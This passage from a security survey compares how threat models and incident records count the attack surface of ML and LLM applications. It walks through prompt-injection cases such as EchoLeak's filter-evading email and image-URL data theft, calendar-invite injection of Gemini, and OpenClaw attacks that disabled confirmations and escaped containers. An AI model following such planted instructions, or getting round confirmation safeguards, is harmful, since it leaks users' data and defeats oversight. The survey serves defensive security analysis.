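|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | attacks, arranged by pipeline stage and the attacker's access and goal | none given |
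| Berryville Institute of Machine Learning | risks | 78 stated, 79 listed |
| Vassilev and colleagues, predictive part | classes of attack | 16 entries, 13 different names |
| Mauri and Damiani | assets and the ways they can fail | six categories of asset, with no fixed number of assets |

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs. It lists 69 risks of individual components and ten of the system as a whole, which makes 79 in total. The stated figure is 78, probably because two risks of the inference algorithm are both numbered 3. Later BIML slides tie the 78 risks to ten components, perhaps counting the whole system as the tenth.

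Many of these risks, such as results that nobody can reproduce and models that memorise their training data, need no attacker. McGraw and colleagues also list six kinds of attack, one for each combination of two aims (manipulating or extracting) and three targets (data, inputs and the model). They name three attack surfaces: data sources, engineering and deployment. The count for the same system is therefore 79, six or three, depending on whether one counts risks, kinds of attack or attack surfaces.

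The NIST taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's goal, so some appear more than once. Clean-label poisoning appears under both availability and integrity, and model poisoning has three identifiers. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder to use. The number of listed attacks may also change, because NIST's publication page reports an error on the page where the attack index begins.

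STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani's method, starts from the assets the operator needs to protect. The analyst lists each asset's functions, works out how each function could fail, and matches the failures to the six threats in Microsoft's STRIDE scheme: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the fraud classifier, the dispute reports are an asset whose function is to supply correct labels. If the labels are false, that function has failed, and the matching threat is tampering.

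None of these totals measures the size of an attack surface. The function that reads dispute reports is one entry point, but it allows at least three of NIST's attack classes (data, targeted and backdoor poisoning) and matches several of the Berryville risks. Splitting a class of attack in two increases the total without changing the system. These lists are more useful for checking that an analysis hasn't missed anything.

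### How researchers measure effort

Research on classical pipelines measures an attacker's effort numerically, usually as a budget that limits what the attacker may do. For black-box attacks, the budget is the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Attackers need fewer queries when each answer gives them more information, so a service that returns exact probabilities is easier to attack than one that returns only a decision. A low query limit does not stop every attack, because some attackers build substitute models without querying the target at all.

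For evasion, researchers also limit the size of the perturbation, which is the difference **r** between the original input and the altered one. They use several measures of size:

- The L0 norm is the number of features changed.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ *r*ᵢ²).
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature.

One attack on a model that reads handwritten digits changed an average of 4% of the pixels, about 31 of 784, and made the model output the attacker's chosen digit 97% of the time. A faster method shifts every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. It caused one digit model to misread the image in 89.4% of cases. After the developers added such examples to the training data with the correct labels, the rate fell to 17.9%. Fixing the size of the shift lets researchers compare the model before and after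 the defence under the same attack.

For poisoning, the budget is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Papernot and colleagues cite a theoretical limit: to guarantee an error rate of at most ε, whatever the learning algorithm, the attacker's share β must satisfy

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 9%. This is a worst case, and cruder attacks have to corrupt more of the data. In experiments with one type of two-class model, attackers had to flip about 40% of the labels at random to degrade the predictions, or 30% if they chose which labels to flip. An attacker who only wants to change a few specific predictions can need far fewer examples. If five of 1,000 equally active merchants colluded, they would control only 0.5% of the dispute reports, which is probably too little to ruin the fraud classifier but might be enough to get their own payments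 approved.

These measures are well defined because the inputs and outputs have a fixed format. Every request to the fraud classifier contains the same fields, so a program can calculate the distance between two requests. The classifier returns a score, so the program can check whether an attack worked by comparing the score with the approval threshold. The training set has a definite number of rows, so a share of it has a clear meaning.

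A well-defined distance can still be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Image researchers keep perturbations small so that people won't notice them, but if nobody reviews a payment by hand, a large change may be as easy as a small one. Features also differ in how much they cost to change. Halving the amount of a fraudulent payment costs the merchant half the proceeds, while entering a false country may cost nothing. Papernot and colleagues describe an early approach that gives each feature its own weight to reflect such differences.

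The budgets also do not account for the work of planting a component in a registry or gaining administrator rights. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) instead scores the feasibility of each attack technique from 0 to 3, based on the protections visible in a project's files and records. When the researchers raised selected protections to the top score, the summary index for KServe, which serves models, fell from 198 to 184, but the worst single risk stayed the same. They changed the scores by hand, so this test shows how their formula responds, not whether attacks became harder. They also state that feasibility is not a probability.

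### Which attacks organisations meet

Evasion by real attackers is well documented, though it often differs from laboratory attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service used by US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors say a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

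Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The sample excluded pages that fooled the detector completely, so it does not show how often evasion succeeds. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in research. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which evaluated a deployed system, likewise concluded that adversarial inputs are not limited to adversarial examples.

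There is less evidence on other attacks. Papernot and colleagues describe gradual poisoning through new inputs as common in spam filtering and network intrusion detection. McGraw and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after it learned from Twitter posts and began producing racist messages. Model extraction and membership inference use valid requests, so a company might not notice them, and a lack of reports would not prove that they are rare.

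For the fraud classifier, these cases suggest that the most likely attacker is a merchant who tries simple tricks until one works. These attempts use up queries, but the merchant has no reason to keep the perturbation small.

### Measuring the fraud classifier

With the access values from the mail-server study, the Manadhata-Wing metric assigns 3 to logged-in merchants, 1 to anyone who can publish in a public registry and 4 to administrators. This example assumes all five methods run with a privilege of 3. These values are illustrative.

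| Method of the fraud classifier | Privilege / access | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Receives scoring requests | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Returns a score | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Reads dispute reports | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Loads a pretrained component | 3/1 | 3.00 |
| Reads the model file | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 6.75 |

The registry accounts for 44% of the total because it is open to anyone. The calculation makes sense in one respect for the component and the model file, because if either contains code that runs when it is loaded, the attacker gains the privilege of the method that loads it.

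Privilege is the wrong measure of the damage from evasion. A merchant who evades the model gets a fraudulent payment approved but gains none of the scoring method's privilege, because the method still works as its programmers intended. If the company moved all five methods to an account with a privilege of 1, the total would fall by two-thirds, to 2.25, but evasion would be just as profitable. If the company instead raised the largest payment it approves automatically from $500 to $5,000, a successful evasion could bring in ten times as much, but the total would stay at 6.75.

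Access rights also don't reflect most of the effort an attack requires. If the company returned "approve" or "decline" instead of an exact score, a merchant could no longer extract a logistic regression by solving equations, and evasion would usually take more queries. The exit point would still contribute 1.00, because the same merchants could use it.

Manadhata and Wing allow analysts to count business losses as damage, so the company could measure damage by the money a merchant could gain instead of by privilege, and effort by the cost of the queries needed instead of by access rights. It could estimate both by testing the classifier with simulated fraud. But a merchant can also use scoring requests to extract the model or trigger a backdoor, and these attacks differ in damage and effort. The company would need a separate ratio for each attack, whereas the metric assigns one to each method.

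## What do published threat models count in an LLM application?

Published threat models for LLM applications list from five to more than a hundred items. They cover similar systems but count different things, such as weaknesses, attack techniques, software layers, or interfaces that an attacker can reach. Only the interfaces resemble the entry and exit points that Manadhata and Wing count.

### What each list counts

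OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that works on software security, publishes two widely cited lists. The Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) names broad risk categories such as prompt injection, supply chain vulnerabilities and sensitive information disclosure. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026) covers systems that act on their own, with categories such as tool misuse and insecure communication between agents. Each list mixes different kinds of item. For example, prompt injection is a method of attack, the supply chain is a place where an attack can start, and disclosure is a result. Both lists have ten items because of their format, so the number does not reflect the size of any system.

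MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS relies on documented attacks, according to *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025). It may therefore omit entry points that nobody is known to have attacked.

NIST and the Berryville Institute, whose lists for classical pipelines appear in the previous section, also cover LLMs. The generative AI part of NIST's taxonomy again counts classes of attack, and the Berryville Institute's separate LLM analysis again counts risks.

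Chang and colleagues' framework, written for the technology company Cisco, has four levels. It reports totals for the first three: 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It does not count the fourth, the exact procedures for carrying out an attack, because they are numerous and change quickly. Of the subtechniques, 25 are types of harmful content, such as hate speech or unauthorised medical advice, which a model might produce with or without an attack. The appendix lists 39 techniques and 111 subtechniques, plus an entry for model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) that has a technique's label and a subtechnique's number. The reported totals are correct only if that entry counts as both.

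In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cover only applications that use the Model Context Protocol, but in more detail. They divided the protocol into four surfaces: the user's interaction with the agent, the client, the messages and their transport, and the server. For each surface, they asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They kept only the 38 threats for which they found evidence from a laboratory or a real incident.

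Other threat models divide the system into layers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published Ken Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026), which applies the MAESTRO threat model to OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. MAESTRO always has the same seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The number of threats depends on the system and the analyst. Huang lists 34 in the first six layers alone.

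Counts for the same system can differ even within one paper. Dehghantanha's survey, written with Sajad Homayoun, marks ten numbered attack surfaces on a diagram of an agent. Its table of attack vectors has eight rows: prompts and content, indexing documents for retrieval, retrieving them, tools, cloud services, memory, communication between agents, and the supply chain. A second table, which compares the vectors with other lists, has seven rows because it omits the one for retrieving documents.

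*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the software definition. It defines an attack surface as an interface through which an attacker with a given level of access can influence a running agent. The benchmark tests agents that order food, help customers in shops and book travel. It covers five surfaces: the user's instructions, the external environment, memory, the results of tools that do not interact with that environment, and the agent's governing instructions, which the paper calls its codebase.

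| List | Publisher or authors | What one item is | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) | OWASP | risk category | 10 |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026) | OWASP | risk category | 10 |
| ATLAS | MITRE | attack technique | no fixed number |
| Adversarial ML taxonomy, generative part | NIST | class of attack | no fixed number |
| MAESTRO | Cloud Security Alliance | layer | 7 |
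| Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | Cisco | objective, technique or subtechnique | 19, 40 or 112 |
| Numbered attack surfaces | Dehghantanha | part of the system | 10 |
| MCP-38 | Shen and colleagues | threat | 38 |
| Risky-Bench | Zheng and colleagues | interface | 5 |

### Which parts of an application the lists cover

The next table compares coverage of eight parts of an LLM application. "Own" means at least one item is mainly about that part, "shared" means a broader item covers it, and "none" means no item covers it. The entries for OWASP and ATLAS draw on the mappings that Dehghantanha and Shen and colleagues published.

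| List | User input | Retrieved content | Tool descriptions | Tool results | Memory | Messages between agents | Outputs | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM | own | own | shared | shared | shared | shared | own | own |
| OWASP Agentic | shared | shared | shared | shared | own | own | shared | own |
| ATLAS | own | own | shared | shared | own | shared | own | own |
| Cisco | own | own | own | shared | own | own | own | own |
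| Dehghantanha | own | own | shared | shared | own | own | shared | own |
| MCP-38 | own | own | own | own | shared | own | own | own |
| Risky-Bench | own | own | none | own | own | none | none | shared |

MAESTRO's layers are headings under which an analyst lists threats, so it does not fit this table. The threats Huang lists for OpenClaw include messages from users, uploaded files, stored memories, messages between agents and malicious plugins. Chang and colleagues rate NIST's coverage of tools, multi-agent systems and the supply chain as partial.

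Chang and colleagues also rate ATLAS as not covering tools and multi-agent systems at all, but Dehghantanha's later mapping matches ATLAS techniques to tool misuse and agent memory poisoning. MITRE may have added some of these techniques in the meantime, or Chang and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard. Their comparison warrants some caution because it gives Cisco's framework full marks on all seven dimensions.

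Dehghantanha observes that the 2025 OWASP list for LLM applications has no dedicated category for agent memory or communication between agents. The later OWASP list has one for each. A builder who checks the email assistant against only the 2025 list could overlook its memory, unless they realise that a poisoned note can count as prompt injection or data poisoning.

Tool descriptions are even easier to miss. When an application connects to a tool server, the server sends each tool's name, description and input specification, which the model reads to decide which tool to use. Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not validate the description, which is free text, so a malicious operator can hide instructions in it without changing any program code. The operator can also give a tool a name very close to a trusted one, or replace an accurate description after someone has approved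 it. In the email assistant example, the company running the third-party tool server could do any of this even if the assistant never calls its tool.

### Where authors draw trust boundaries

Authors broadly agree that outside text is dangerous once it enters the context, but they differ on how many other boundaries to draw. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, study language models that companies offer as cloud services. They place trust boundaries:

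- between the caller and the provider's interface
- between customers whose requests share the same running model
- inside the context, between the developer's instructions, the user's messages and third-party content
- between the customer and the provider
- between the provider and its suppliers of data, models and software.

Of these five, Zhou and colleagues note, only the boundary inside the context has no enforcement point in current models.

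Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, draws a boundary around each of seven layers, which differ from MAESTRO's: foundation, cognitive, memory, tool execution, coordination, ecosystem and governance. For each layer, Chu states what the system trusts. The memory layer accepts retrieved entries as reliable, the tool layer accepts tool results as facts, and the coordination layer accepts messages from other agents according to their role. A system should give the developer's instructions the most authority and text from the environment the least, but Chu argues that most agents in effect treat such text as highly trustworthy, and that this is the root cause of indirect prompt injection.

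Zheng and colleagues and Dehghantanha also disagree about how much access an attacker needs. Zheng and colleagues classify memory and tool results as surfaces that require access to the agent's internal state. Dehghantanha says an attacker can poison memory by interacting with the agent earlier or by writing something that it later reads. The evidence favours Dehghantanha, at least for some systems. Chu cites an experiment in which 98.2% of attempts to plant false memories through ordinary queries succeeded. Similarly, whoever runs a third-party tool server controls its results without breaking into anything.

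This disagreement matters for measurement because Manadhata and Wing divide by the value of the access rights an attacker needs. With the mail-server values, their method would divide the contribution of the email assistant's memory by 4 if altering it requires an administrator's rights, and by 1 if a stranger's email is enough.

### Does the model belong to the trusted part?

A system's "trusted computing base" is the set of components that its security depends on. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights (its learned parameters), the system prompt, the sandboxes that contain tools, the storage for passwords and keys, and the index of the organisation's own documents. Dehghantanha excludes user input, external content and tool outputs, and says the application must treat whatever the model writes as untrusted, even though the weights are in the trusted base.

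These positions are compatible, because "trusted" here means that the system depends on a component, whether or not it deserves trust. The weights need protection from tampering because an attacker who replaces them may compromise the whole system. The model's requests also need checking, because an email containing hidden instructions may lead the model to produce a harmful request without any change to the weights.

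Ordinary code can check that an email address is on an approved list, but it usually can't tell whether the user would want a given paragraph sent there. For decisions like that, the email assistant still depends on the model's judgement, even if its designers have labelled the output untrusted. Shen and colleagues list overreliance on a model's own safeguards as a separate threat, since an attacker can look for inputs that get past them.

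Zhou and colleagues treat the model provider as a possible adversary. A provider or a reseller could read customers' data, substitute a different model for the one they are paying for, or misreport usage. Dehghantanha calls the compromise of closed providers an external risk and excludes it from the analysis. In practice, most customers have little choice but to trust the provider. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

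The choice affects which functions count as entry points. If the designer of the email assistant puts the model inside the trusted part, the function that sends email is only an exit point, as in the first section's table. If the model is outside, that function also receives an address and a message from an untrusted source, so it counts as an entry point too, even though the assistant has not changed. Two analysts must therefore agree on whether the model is inside the trusted part before they can compare their counts.

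### Why the totals cannot be compared

A threat can belong to more than one category. When Shen and colleagues matched their 38 threats to the OWASP list for LLM applications, six threats fell into two categories each, for a total of 44 matches. With the agentic list, seven threats fell into two categories each, for a total of 45.

The number of threats also varies widely by category. Ten of the 38 threats fall under OWASP's supply chain category, but only one falls under vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern retrieval, and one under unbounded consumption, which concerns runaway costs. A category marked "present" could therefore represent one threat or ten.

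Authors also don't always agree on which category a threat belongs in. The next table compares Dehghantanha's mapping with the OWASP categories that Shen and colleagues assign to the closest threats in their list.

| Attack vector | OWASP LLM categories in Dehghantanha's mapping | Categories for the closest MCP-38 threats |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and content | prompt injection | prompt injection; data and model poisoning |
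| Indexing for retrieval | data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | data and model poisoning |
| Tools | improper output handling; excessive agency | improper output handling; excessive agency |
| Cloud services | excessive agency; unbounded consumption | excessive agency; unbounded consumption |
| Memory | prompt injection; data and model poisoning | misinformation |
| Communication between agents | prompt injection; excessive agency | prompt injection |
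| Supply chain | supply chain | supply chain |

The largest difference concerns memory. Shen and colleagues have no separate threat for it and mention memory poisoning as an example of "agent logic drift", in which an attacker gradually shifts an agent's goals. They match that threat to misinformation in the first OWASP list and to goal hijack and rogue agents in the agentic list, even though the agentic list has a category called memory and context poisoning.

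Some of their other matches are also hard to explain. They classify hidden instructions in a tool's description as a supply chain threat, but hidden instructions in the description of one of the tool's inputs as data and model poisoning. The attacker, the route and the model's mistake can be the same in both cases. They also say that three threats, including the replacement of an approved tool description, have no counterpart in OWASP's lists, yet their table assigns all three to OWASP's supply chain categories.

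Some categories have no counterpart in another list. None of Dehghantanha's vectors maps to OWASP's categories for sensitive information disclosure, system prompt leakage or misinformation. This may not be an oversight, because those categories describe the results of an attack, while the vectors describe how an attacker gets in. The mapping also lists no direct equivalent in ATLAS for an attack that spreads widely between agents, although ATLAS has techniques for poisoning memory.

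Dividing an application into layers does not solve the problem of overlap. Huang puts prompt injection through messages and uploaded files in MAESTRO's foundation model layer, but puts the tool misuse it causes in the agent framework layer. Chu assigns indirect prompt injection to tool execution. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses five layers, with direct prompt injection in the user interface layer and indirect injection through plugins in the application layer. Its method is different from Mauri and Damiani's, which has the same name.

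Chu argues that a category can hide differences that matter for defence. For example, OWASP's prompt injection label covers two different attacks. One adds a calculated string of characters to a request so that the model ignores its safety training, and the other passes harmful instructions from one agent to the next. Chu recommends training the model specifically to resist the first, and authentication between agents against the second. The example supports the argument, although Chu uses OWASP's 2023 list, and the rows of the table give the label to only two attacks, not the three stated in its caption.

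These differences affect how a single attack is counted. Suppose a stranger's email gets the email assistant to save a false note, and a week later the note causes the assistant to forward contracts to an outside address. The attack combines three threats from MCP-38: indirect prompt injection, logic drift through memory, and data exfiltration. Shen and colleagues map those threats to four categories in each OWASP list. In Cisco's framework, the attack uses at least three techniques under three objectives. Zheng and colleagues would count two surfaces, the environment and memory.

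The totals also barely change when the system does. If the builder removed the email function, the assistant would have one fewer way to send data out, but it could still leak data through web requests and the tool server. Information disclosure and excessive agency would still apply, and the OWASP list would still have ten categories.

It makes sense to use these lists as checklists, like those for classical pipelines, and the more detailed lists work better for this. Shen and colleagues checked five MCP security tools against their list of 38 threats. They state that the tools together cover at most 18, but their table lists only ten different threats as covered. The figure of 18 is probably too high because several tools detect the same threats. None of the five covers indirect prompt injection through data, a gap that a list with the single label "prompt injection" could have hidden.

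### Entry points that most lists share, and those that few include

User input, retrieved content and the supply chain appear in nearly every list, and most also cover memory. Fewer list messages between agents separately, and in the coverage table only Cisco's framework and MCP-38 list tool descriptions separately. This partly reflects what researchers have studied. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers in *Toward Secure LLM Agents* and found that prompt injection and the hijacking of tools dominate the field, while corrupted memory and attacks that spread between agents are emerging concerns. An entry point that few authors mention may therefore still be unsafe.

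The following table compares these parts with their nearest counterparts in the fraud classifier.

| Part of an LLM application | In the email assistant | Nearest counterpart in the fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|
| User input | the user's chat | scoring requests with fixed fields |
| Retrieved content | inbox, calendar, shared documents, web pages | none when it scores a payment |
| Tool descriptions | text from the tool server | none |
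| Tool results | replies from the tool server | none |
| Memory | saved notes | nightly retraining on dispute reports |
| Messages between agents | none, because it works alone | none |
| Outputs | answers, emails, web and tool requests | scores |
| Supply chain | the model and the tool server | the pretrained component |

The classifier has no equivalent of tool descriptions, tool results or messages between agents, because it does not choose tools or take instructions from other programs. Other classical pipelines may look up stored data, such as a customer's past purchases, when they make a prediction. This resembles retrieval, but the data normally fill fixed fields and do not serve as instructions to the model.

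The assistant's memory has a partial equivalent in the classifier's training data. A dishonest merchant's dispute report can influence the classifier's later scores, just as a stranger's email can influence the assistant's later actions. But the report takes effect only through retraining, which combines it with many other examples, and the operator can test the new model before using it. A single saved note may be enough to change the assistant's behaviour the next time the assistant reads it.

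The supply chain is the most similar part. Both systems depend on models that someone else trained, and both could load a backdoored one. The email assistant also depends on a tool server that another company still controls while the assistant is running, so checking the server once before installation is not enough.

Zhou and colleagues identify further differences between LLM services and earlier machine-learning services. Both can leak the model or reveal whether a record was in the training data. An LLM provider also promises that the model will refuse certain requests, so getting it to comply is an attack. Because the service processes many customers' requests together and reuses earlier work to save time, one customer may be able to infer another's prompts from how quickly the service responds. Someone observing encrypted traffic may be able to infer a response from packet sizes.

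These leaks are exit points, even though no function is designed to return the information. Most of the lists omit them, but Shen and colleagues include leakage between customers of a shared MCP host. They also treat tool descriptions as an exit point, because the descriptions can reveal a server's capabilities and internal system names to any client that connects.

A few lists count the person who approves an agent's actions as part of the attack surface. Shen and colleagues describe two such threats: a misleading approval request, and requests so frequent that the user stops reading them. OWASP's agentic list has a category for exploiting people's trust in agents. Requiring the user's approval before the email assistant sends each message would add a check on an outward route. It would also give an attacker a new target, because a stranger's email could influence how the assistant describes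 the message awaiting approval.

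## Which entry points appear in recorded incidents?

In the public record, attackers have mostly reached LLM applications through software that people install or through stolen passwords and access keys, while researchers have concentrated on hidden instructions in emails, documents and web pages. Most of the cases below come from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), whose July 2026 release labels each of its 68 case studies an "incident" or an "exercise". Excluding the first six, 16 are incidents and 46 are exercises, which are mostly demonstrations by security researchers. None of the 16 incidents shows an attacker succeeding with hidden instructions in content that an assistant reads.

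### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of the agent OpenClaw (MITRE, 2026). Its staff took incidents that the security community had reported and matched the attackers' steps to techniques in ATLAS. They then graphed the attack pathways to see which techniques recurred. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the recurring ones "chokepoint techniques".

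The investigation covers four cases:

- On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that were open to the internet, some with no login. The researcher read stored keys for connected services and gave the agent commands through its chat window. In at least one instance this led to root access inside the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.
- On 26 January, the same researcher published a "skill", an add-on for OpenClaw, with hidden instructions that made agents contact the researcher's server.
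- On 1 February, researchers at DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could take over the user's computer. The page stole an access token, turned off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation and escaped from the container.
- On 3 February, researchers at HiddenLayer used hidden instructions on a web page to make OpenClaw run a script. The script planted lasting instructions in the system prompt, so the researchers could send further commands later.

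The common techniques MITRE lists include direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's own tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. The one-click attack relied on a flaw in how OpenClaw handled connections from a browser, so it needed no prompt injection.

ATLAS labels all four cases as exercises, and one person carried out two of them. The graph therefore shows what a few demonstrations had in common, which may differ from what criminals do. MITRE suggests using a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. In its table, most of the OpenClaw techniques are "demonstrated", meaning researchers have only shown that they are possible, while supply chain compromise and sending data out through the agent's tools are "realized", meaning they have been used in real attacks. These ratings don't measure how often the attacks happen.

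The size of a case can also be unclear. MITRE's report lists more than 4,000 downloads of the poisoned skill in an hour, while the ATLAS entry lists 16 users who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The researcher had exploited flaws in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy, which probably explains the larger number.

### Eight cases from 2025 and 2026

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in detail:

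1. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions read like a normal business request. This gets them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential data.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically and so sends the data out. The program blocks unknown sites, but the request passes through a Microsoft Teams service that it trusts.

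EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to steal data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. ATLAS supports Willison's view, since it includes 2023 demonstrations that leaked ChatGPT and Google Bard conversations through image addresses.

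EchoLeak also shows how easily an inventory can miss an exit point. Copilot could not send email by itself, but the data left through the window that displayed its answers. The first section's table for the email assistant lists answers as returning to the user. If the chat window loads images from the web, the table is incomplete, because answers can also carry data out.

A calendar invitation can start a similar attack. In August 2025, researchers at SafeBreach put instructions in the title of an event and sent the invitation to a user of Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title, and an ordinary reply such as "Thanks" then triggered the instructions. The researchers could delete events, operate lights and windows in a connected home, and send calendar or email data to an outside server through a web request. An assistant that cannot change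 the calendar, like the one in the worked example, would still be vulnerable to this kind of data theft.

The third demonstration, from 2026, targeted an automated workflow in which Anthropic's Claude Code reads reports and comments posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Microsoft researchers planted instructions there that made the agent reveal an access key. Anthropic had isolated the agent's shell commands from such secrets, but not its file-reading function. Anthropic fixed the flaw six days after Microsoft reported it.

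In July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to add code to the official extension for the coding assistant Amazon Q. The code would have started an agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered extension four days later, but a syntax error stopped the added code from running.

Two months later, an attacker stole emails through a tool server for AI agents, published as a package that appeared to come from the email service Postmark. The attacker published working versions first, waited until the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that secretly copied every outgoing email to the attacker. The model behaved as the user wanted, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. The email assistant would face the same problem if the company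 behind its tool server turned dishonest.

The security company Aviatrix reports that attackers uploaded more than 230 malicious skills to OpenClaw's marketplace between 27 and 29 January 2026. Many posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, and the attackers designed them to steal wallets and browser data. *ClawHavoc*, an online account of the campaign, blames the marketplace for lacking controls that older software registries had built up over 15 years.

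On 17 February, someone with a stolen publishing token released a version of the coding assistant Cline that installed OpenClaw without telling the user. F5's *Weekly Threat Bulletin* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Aviatrix counts these as about 4,000 affected systems, although one system can download a package more than once.

The most recent case is reported in The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error responses that instructed AI agents to provide the user's login name, the agent's task and operating instructions, and other details that the developer's queries did not require. In early December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent these instructions to counter suspected automated abuse, and said it would no longer deliver such measures as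 prompts. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data.

A tampered copy of the tool is unlikely, because the developer found that the connection had a valid certificate and that a different program received the same response. However, the developer's checks all came from one computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

The table classifies all eight cases. The entry point is where the attacker's text or code first enters the system, and "in the wild" means someone used the method outside a researcher's test.

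| Case | Entry point | Trust boundary crossed | Exit point | Did the user have to act? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | email | outside text to context | image loaded by the chat window | asked Copilot a question | demonstration |
| Gemini | calendar invitation | outside text to context | web request, in one version | asked about events, then replied | demonstration |
| Claude Code workflow | text on GitHub | outside text to context | the agent's written output | no | demonstration |
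| Amazon Q | source code repository | outsider's code to official release | none; the aim was deletion | installed the update | in the wild, failed |
| Postmark package | tool server package | package registry to user's system | outgoing email | installed the update and sent email | in the wild |
| OpenClaw skills | agent marketplace | marketplace to user's computer | the skill's outgoing connection | installed the skill | in the wild |
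| Cline | software package | stolen publishing rights to user's computer | none known | installed the update | in the wild |
| Alibaba Cloud | tool result | provider's response to context | address given in the response, with no known use | let an agent query the cloud | in the wild, by the provider |

In almost every case, the user took some action as part of normal work. Even a "zero-click" attack like EchoLeak needs the user to ask the assistant a question. Counting clicks would therefore understate how often attackers can use these entry points.

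### Older cases from classical systems

The next table codes six ATLAS cases involving classical systems the same way. Tay, the chatbot that learned from Twitter posts, counts as classical here because the attack worked by changing what it learned.

| Case | Entry point | Trust boundary crossed | Exit point | Did the user have to act? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | public posts | public text to learning data | Tay's own posts | no | in the wild |
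| Proofpoint email filter (2019) | test emails | outside email to filter | scores that the filter returned | no | demonstration |
| Clearview AI (2020) | account registration | outsider to private code store | downloads of code and keys | no | researchers |
| ID.me (2020–21) | photos and identity documents | applicant's evidence to identity check | approval decision | no | in the wild |
| PyTorch (2022) | software package | public registry to developer's computer | outgoing connection | installed the package | in the wild |
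| Phishing detector (2022) | images on web pages | attacker's page to detector | block-or-allow decision | no | in the wild, mostly failed |

The ID.me case is the fraud with wigs described earlier. ATLAS records at least 180 false claims and $3.4 million in payments, while NIST's account gives $2.5 million. Another attack, on a tax authority's facial recognition system, cost more than $77 million, according to a MITRE fact sheet. In the phishing case, altered logos got past the part of the detector that compares brands, but other parts still flagged the pages.

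When attackers targeted a classical model directly, they supplied an input and benefited from the output. In the EchoLeak and Gemini attacks, the attacker's text entered by one route and the victim's data left by another. The victim's own request started the process, which ran with the victim's permissions. An analyst can describe the ID.me attack by naming one entry point and one decision, but a description of EchoLeak must also include the files that Copilot could read and the program that displayed its answer.

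The supply chain cases differ much less. The PyTorch attackers gave a malicious package the same name as a genuine component, and the installer fetched the wrong one. The attack resembles the Postmark and Cline cases, and would work against software that uses no machine learning.

### Listed entry points without incidents

The next table maps the cases in ATLAS and those described above to seven of the eight parts of an LLM application listed in the previous section. It leaves out outputs, which are exit points.

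| Part of the application | In the wild | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| User input | tools for bypassing safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service; large-scale copying of Claude's abilities | code execution in a mathematics chatbot |
| Retrieved content | a malware file with instructions for AI scanners, which failed on the models tested | EchoLeak, Gemini and many others |
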